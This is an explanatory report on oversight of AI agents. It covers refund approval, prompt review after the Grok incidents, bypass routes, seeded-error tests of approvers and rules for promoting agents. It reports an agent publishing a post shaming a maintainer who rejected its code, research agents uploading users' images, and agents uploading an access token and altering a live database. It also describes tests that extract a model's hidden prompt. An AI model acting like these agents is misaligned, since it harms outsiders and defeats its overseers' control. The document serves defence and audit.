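On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, explained the error to a US Senate committee on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission. The agency had run an exercise during a change of shift. The day supervisor thought the midnight shift would handle the exercise and wasn't in the watch centre. The recording that started it included the word "exercise" three times, but also the words "This is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real and sent the live alert. No procedure required anyone else to agree first.

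Phone carriers and most broadcasters passed the alert on within seconds. Hawaii's emergency management agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

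After its false missile alert, Hawaii required two people to activate and verify every test and real missile alert. It also set up a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The state also prepared a template for corrections, MPR News (2018) reported.

McGinnis concluded that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one officer was mistaken. But two officers might both believe the same confusing recording, so the second officer should confirm the threat with the military command that reports launches.

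Confirmation takes time that people may need to find shelter. Hawaii estimated that it would have 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public before a missile hit. A 30-second check uses about 4% of the shorter period, which seems reasonable to avoid another false alert. But if the second officer doesn't answer, the agency can't treat silence as a refusal. It needs a third officer who can step in at once. Earthquake warnings may give people only seconds, so some systems send them automatically when instruments detect strong enough shaking.

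A model can translate a warning in advance, but it shouldn't decide that an emergency exists. If a shop learns that a batch of its kettles is a fire risk, two people can confirm the batch number with the manufacturer. Software can then send the prepared notice to every buyer in the order database.

### The instructions behind a public chatbot

One edit to a public chatbot's prompt can change thousands of answers, so the prompt needs the same approval as a press release. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about other subjects, such as HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

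xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it said someone had circumvented it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February, a co-founder had blamed an earlier episode on an employee's unapproved change.

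In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks. According to NDTV, xAI traced them to a faulty update to separate code that fed the bot, and the update was live for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. He recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever the live prompt changes. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the published prompts on 18 November 2025. Either the live prompts had not changed in ten months or the public copy was out of date.

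A review that employees can bypass gives little protection, so software should enforce it. The shop could set its chatbot to start only if the fingerprint of its prompt matches an approved version, and the same software could publish that version. The fingerprint has to cover every standing instruction the model receives, because Grok's bad instructions in July came from code outside the language model. Testing the chatbot with a hundred ordinary questions before release would also help. Grok's fault in May appeared in answers about television and baseball, so such a test would probably have exposed it.

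### When an agent publishes on its own

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it because the project required contributions to come from people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he considers the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

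The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and apologised. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. His anonymity makes his account hard to check. He also described running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. These precautions protect the operator's own files and logins, but they didn't protect Shambaugh, who, like the target in the UK AISI test, was a stranger with no say in the safeguards.

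An operator can prevent this by letting the agent write drafts but not publish them. As with payments, software outside the agent should hold the password and publish only what a person has approved.

Agents can also publish material without writing a post. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites without the company's knowledge, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). The links weren't publicly listed. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, which is not the same as agreeing to have their images posted on other websites. OpenAI needed the hosting companies' help to remove the images, and some were still online when it disclosed the uploads.

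An approval rule that covered only emails and posts would have missed these uploads. The shop should treat any tool call that sends data outside the company as a message, and allow its agents to reach only those outside sites on an approved list.

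## Testing the separation and changing it

The controls on payments, access and messages protect the shop only if the agent cannot bypass them, so the shop should look for ways to bypass them before it tests the controls themselves.

### Looking for a way around the checks

A list of the agent's tools will miss some of the ways it can cause an effect, such as money leaving the bank account. It works better to start from the effect and list every login, key and program that can cause it.

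| Route to a refund | Who or what can use it | What the shop finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's refund tool | The agent | Every request passes the policy engine |
| The payment company's website | The owner | No engine, but the login needs the owner's security key |
| An interface left over from the old website | Any program with an old key | No check at all, so the shop closes it |
| A nightly script that retries failed refunds | Anyone who can edit the script, including the agent | The shop removes the agent's editing rights and sends retries through the engine |

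IMDA recommends issuing and tracking all agents' identities and permissions in a central system. That makes the list easier to write, but the system won't include a password that someone pasted into a script.

The shop can also compare its bank statement with the engine's log. Suppose the bank paid 1,240 refunds last month and the log contains 1,236 permissions. Four refunds either bypassed the engine or reused an old permission. Software can run this comparison on every payment each night, but it detects a way around the engine only after something has used it.

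Someone has to attempt forbidden actions to find gaps in the separation that nobody has used yet. According to a case study from IMDA, the property company City Developments had a consultancy, Knovel, test whether its internal agent kept staff to the data they were entitled to see. The tests covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions. A single direct request for a hotel's revenue would have tested only the easiest refusal. The testers then compared the agent's answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

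### Cases on both sides of each limit

A fixed rule is most likely to be wrong at its boundary, so each limit needs a test case just inside it and another just outside. These cases test the shop's policy for refunds of up to £500.

| Limit | The engine should allow | The engine should stop |
|---|---|---|
| £500 per refund | £500.00 | £500.01 |
| 30 days after delivery | A claim on day 30 | A claim on day 31 |
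| The price paid | £300 on a £400 order with £100 already refunded | £300.01 on the same order |
| £2,000 in 24 hours | £450 when the total is £1,550 | The second of two £450 claims that arrive together when the total is £1,350 |

Each case should satisfy every condition other than the one it tests, and if a claim is refused, the tester should also check the reason. Otherwise the day-31 claim might be refused because it belongs to the wrong customer, leaving the date rule untested.

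Missing data needs its own test. The policy denies a refund if the courier delivered the order more than 30 days ago. If the courier has no record of the delivery, the engine may treat that condition as false and allow the refund. The tester can also delete one line from a copy of the policy and run all the cases again. If they all still pass, no case was testing that line.

### Planting errors for the approver

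The shop can measure a supervisor's catch rate by planting requests it knows to be wrong, called *seeded errors*, among the real ones.

Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, where the software aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did when auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through, even though the added images don't always look realistic.

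About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This held only when the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. They found that reliability grew as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

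**kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).**

By this formula, 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 about 390.

At the airport's rate, a supervisor who handles 100 requests a day would see three seeded requests a day, so she would need nearly seven working weeks to see 100 seeded requests. If she stopped 80 of those 100, her true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%.

The engine must block every seeded request even if the supervisor approves it, and neither she nor the agent should be able to see which requests are seeded. She should know that the tests happen, as the screeners did. The best seeds are copies of real past mistakes with new names and amounts, because an obviously fake request tests only how well she spots fakes. The shop should keep the tests going permanently, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones and her catch rate may fall if the seeds stop.

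The catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They also wrongly rejected 10% of correct ratings. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found a similar pattern with models. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. A shop that plants only obvious errors, such as a £6,000 refund for a £60 kettle, will get a misleadingly high catch rate, so it should report results for easy and hard errors separately.

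An approver's beliefs about the agent also affect how much it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a model check drafts that could each contain one wrong figure. Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes, and a missed error meant losing ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong. In one test the true rate was 30%. When told it was 3%, the model made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. A prompt that describes the agent as highly reliable could therefore weaken the check on it.

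Whoever improves the approver should see only some of the seeds, so that the rest can be used to test it. The safety company Apollo Research shared some attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested auto mode on attacks it had not shared. The updated version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Testing only on the shared attacks could not have shown whether the improvement carried over to new ones.

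### Five measures to keep

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded errors stopped, divided by seeded errors shown | It falls, or is too low for approval to be worth its cost |
| False alarm rate | Harmless requests refused, divided by all harmless requests | Staff start looking for ways around the approver |
| Time per review | From opening the request to deciding | Ten seconds for a check that needs a phone call |
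| Approval rate by reviewer | Approvals divided by decisions, on similar requests | One reviewer is far from the others |
| Overrides | How often a person changes what the agent, rule or approver decided | None at all, or many against the same rule |

IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. Comparing reviewers is fair only if the software assigns requests at random, since a reviewer who gets all the bank-detail changes should refuse more requests than the others.

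A low override rate can't show by itself whether a reviewer is still checking, so *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends periodic seeded checks. Suppose a supervisor correctly stops eight of 1,000 requests. If she catches 80% of errors, there were about ten errors and she missed two. If she catches 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's coding study, there were about 59 and she missed 51.

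### How many clean actions are enough

The shop may want to stop approving an action once the agent has proved reliable. If each action is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is about

**3/n.**

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* actions without an error. Supporting a claim that fewer than 0.1% of actions are wrong therefore takes about 3,000 actions without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety. A single error in the 3,000 actions raises the bound to about 0.16%. The shop would then need about 4,750 actions to support the same claim.

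A request counts as clean only if someone checked the action properly. If reviewers catch only a share *h* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(*hn*). After 3,000 requests with no error found, the bound is 0.125% for reviewers who catch 80% of errors and 0.74% for those who catch 13.6%. The second group would need to find no errors in about 22,000 requests to support the 0.1% claim.

Published promotion rules require much less. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) lets an agent start acting without prior approval after four weeks in which people accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. The agent can move to full autonomy within its domain after eight more weeks with over 99% accuracy and no critical incident, if it also passes security tests and several managers sign off. The acceptance rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. Eight weeks without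 a critical incident are statistically compatible with a 31% chance of one in any given week.

Clean runs also can't show that actions with rare, large losses are safe without approval. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is 4p on a £40 refund but £60 on a change to a supplier's bank details that puts £60,000 at risk. If a review costs £25 and catches 80% of errors, requiring approval for new bank details pays for itself until the error rate falls below about 0.07%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 4,100 clean changes, or about a century for a shop that makes 40 a year.

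### When old results stop applying

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the 3/*n* bound requires independent events and a constant probability of error. A new model version has a different probability, so the count has to start again. Different inputs can matter just as much. Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's own figures, but Ji and colleagues found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, as BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports.

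An adversary breaks both assumptions. The shop might pay 3,000 honest claims correctly, then meet a fraudster who finds a wording the agent always accepts. He will use it again and tell his friends, so the errors are neither independent nor rare.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets, the results are still genuine after a crash, but they no longer justify the same limits, even though nobody has changed the agent. Shajari's system would then cut the agent's authority and reject orders approved under the old limits but not yet sent. Shajari tested it only in simulated trading. The shop can copy the rejection step by giving each set of limits a version number and having the engine reject any queued refund with an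 old number.

Some events should make the shop sort an action again among its four classes.

| Trigger | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new version of the agent's or the approver's model | Repeat the seeded tests and restart the count of clean actions |
| A new tool or connection | List the routes again |
| A higher limit | Recalculate the loss, and count only clean actions of the new size |
| A new kind of customer, form or market | Test on a sample of the new cases |
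| An incident or a near miss | Restore approval first, then look for the cause |
| A change in the law | Check whether a person must now decide |

IMDA suggests matching the review to the change, with a lighter review for a reworded prompt than for a new model. But a small edit can have large effects, as Grok's prompt change did, so even the lighter review should include the seeded tests.

Near misses are worth recording because they show what an agent will attempt. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes cases of agents uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and trying to change the structure of a live database. When a control blocks such an attempt, the shop should still ask what would have happened without it.

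### From suggestion to running alone

The shop can use intermediate steps between approving every action and approving none. Weber and Taneja propose that an agent move to less supervision only with evidence and a person's recorded consent, but return to more supervision automatically when quality drops. This makes sense because needless supervision usually costs less than a run of bad payments. One of their conditions for promotion needs changing. It requires fewer corrections than three review periods earlier, so an agent that had never needed a correction could not qualify. Their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's writing and didn't test whether the promotion rules work.

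Suppose the shop gets eight claims a day for £200 refunds where the only evidence of damage is a customer's photograph, and it wants its agent to handle them. No fixed rule can judge the photograph. If a review costs £3 and catches 80% of wrong proposals, and false alarms cost the same as for the £40 refund, approval saves more than it costs as long as more than about 2.2% of proposals are wrong.

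| Step | What happens | Condition for moving up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | A clerk decides, then sees the agent's answer | 50 claims with no wrong payment suggested | |
| Approve each action | The agent proposes and a clerk consents | 375 requests with no error found, by clerks who catch 80% of seeded errors | Errors in more than 2% of requests |
| Sample afterwards | The engine pays within its limits, and a senior clerk rechecks a random quarter | 150 rechecked refunds with no error | Two errors in any 100 rechecked refunds |
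| Run alone | The limits, the log and a small monthly sample remain | | An incident, or any other trigger in the table above |

If no errors are detected, the 375 requests indicate an error rate below 1%, since 3/(0.8 × 375) = 0.01. The 150 rechecked refunds indicate a rate below 2% under live conditions, provided the senior clerk misses nothing. These conditions are strict, since an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of getting through the second step without a detected error. The shop should decide before it starts counting whether to start again or check more cases after one error.

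The whole process takes about four months, and the model's maker may release a new version before it ends. If each new version had to start over, the refund might never reach the last step. *Soei* (2026) proposes similar levels for coding agents, with software that replays stored tasks and automatically demotes an agent whose results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The shop could run the new version on its 525 stored claims in an afternoon, with payments switched off. If it gets them right, the refund can resume at "sample afterwards". It shouldn't go straight to running alone, because the stored claims don't test it against new tricks.

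A promotion should cover one kind of action, not everything the agent does. *PegasusAI Studio* already lets its agent read files and edit a user's own workflow without approval, but would require evidence of reliability before letting it resubmit a repaired job unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar limits at companies that use auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each call by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to market the product, so they show how some customers use it but not how well their choices work.

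### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs records that the agent didn't write and results that someone can reproduce.

| Ask for | Sign that the control exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| A list of routes, matched against actual payments | The list covers only the agent's official tools |
| The accounts that propose, approve and pay | Two of them share a login |
| Each decision, with the reviewer, time, facts seen and reason | Hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart, and almost no refusals |
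| The log, and who can change it | The agent writes it or can delete entries |
| Seeded test results for each reviewer | A policy promises tests, but nobody has the results |
| Dates of changes to models, tools and limits | The model is newer than the last test |

Even established testing programmes can have gaps in their records. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) charted the share of US airports that had not reported their screeners' results on added threat images between 2009 and 2014.

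In a discussion of February 2026 internal control guidance for generative AI, the accounting firm EY observes that many companies can control a final output but can't consistently document the inputs and model output behind it. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* suggests asking who is responsible for each judgement, what evidence they used and what the reviewer assessed independently.

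The agent's explanation is weak evidence even when the log is complete. Dayos's fortnightly audits use a record of the agent's reasoning and a confidence score for each action, but IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately describe its actions. The reviewer should therefore also compare each access grant with the identity system's own record.

Auditors often trace a small sample of transactions, which can miss a hidden route around approval. If all 25 payments in a sample have proper approvals, up to 11% of all payments could still lack one, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound. Using software to match every payment to an approval removes most of that uncertainty. The auditor should also use the agent's credentials to try to send a £1 refund directly through the payment company. If the refund goes through, the agent can make payments without the approver.
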